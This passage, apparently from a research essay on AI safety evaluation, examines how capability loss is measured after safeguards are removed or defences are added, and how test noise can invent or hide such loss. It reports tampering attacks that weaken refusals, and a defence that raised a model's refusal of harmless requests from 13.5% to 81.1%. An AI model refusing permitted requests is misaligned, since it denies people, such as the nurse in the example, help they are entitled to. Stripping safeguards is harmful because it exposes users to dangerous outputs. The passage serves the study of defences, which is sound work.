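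Their results also show that the loss depends on the method used to remove the safeguards. Models whose refusal they had weakened with a direct edit wrote answers about as good as the original models did. A test of 100 questions could have missed a modest loss, but the result fits the small changes that Nguyen and colleagues found on MMLU. A capability check of one method is therefore weak evidence about another, even on the same model.

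### When a missed loss hides the price of a defence

Even a small loss of capability from a safety measure can matter because it affects every user. If a model answers a million questions a day and a safety measure lowers its accuracy by two percentage points, users receive 20,000 more wrong answers a day. A check with 560 questions would usually fail to detect a loss of this size.

Some losses don't show up on standard capability benchmarks, however many questions researchers use. Zhang and colleagues tested an existing defence called RB on the Mistral model. The model's MMLU score barely changed, from 59.06% to 58.99%, and its average over six benchmarks rose slightly. But on three sets of harmless requests chosen because they resemble harmful ones, the share it refused rose from 13.5% to 81.1%. A developer who looked only at the capability scores would miss this increase, which might make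 the model useless to a nurse asking about overdoses.

*Beyond Creed* treats similar MMLU and ARC-Challenge scores as evidence that the best style of training does not make a model refuse too much. Those scores can show that the model still answers ordinary exam questions, but testing for excessive refusal requires harmless requests that sound dangerous.

A loss of capability can look like an improvement in safety. After malicious tampering, the smallest Qwen3 base model in TamperBench had an average harmfulness score of 0.76, and the largest had 0.84. The two refused about equally often, but the smaller model's replies were less specific and less convincing. A defence that damaged a model's ability to write could lower its harmfulness score in the same way.

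Hossain and colleagues also report refusals separately. After malicious attacks, the TAR model still refused 38% of harmful requests, compared with 10% for the undefended model. At least part of TAR's benefit therefore comes from a stronger safeguard, although TAR also greatly reduces the model's ability.

### Losses that noise invents

A noisy check can also make a harmless defence appear to reduce capability. With 560 questions and a discordance rate of 0.15, a model whose true accuracy has not changed will show a loss of two points or more about 11% of the time. With 100 questions and the same discordance rate, it will show a loss of at least five points about 10% of the time. A developer who trusts such a result may abandon a good safeguard, and a researcher may dismiss a dangerous attack because it seems to damage the model's capability.

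Relative limits on capability loss are more likely to fail weak models by chance. If a model starts at 20%, a limit of 10% of its starting score allows a loss of only two percentage points. On a test of 560 questions, about one in nine versions with no true loss would fail.

Differences in test settings can make an unchanged model appear to have lost capability. Nguyen and colleagues measured the unmodified Qwen3-14B in two experiments. It scored 75.6% on a random sample of 500 MMLU questions in one and 64.8% on a random sample of 1,000 in the other. The 10.8-point gap is more than four standard errors, so the choice of questions is very unlikely to explain it. The paper describes the same scoring method for both tests, and no other model's scores differed by more than about three points. Something else about the two runs probably differed, such as the prompt or the model's settings. Comparisons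 with modified versions may still be sound within each experiment, but using 75.6% as the score before an intervention and 64.8% as the score after it would show a false loss of about 11 points.
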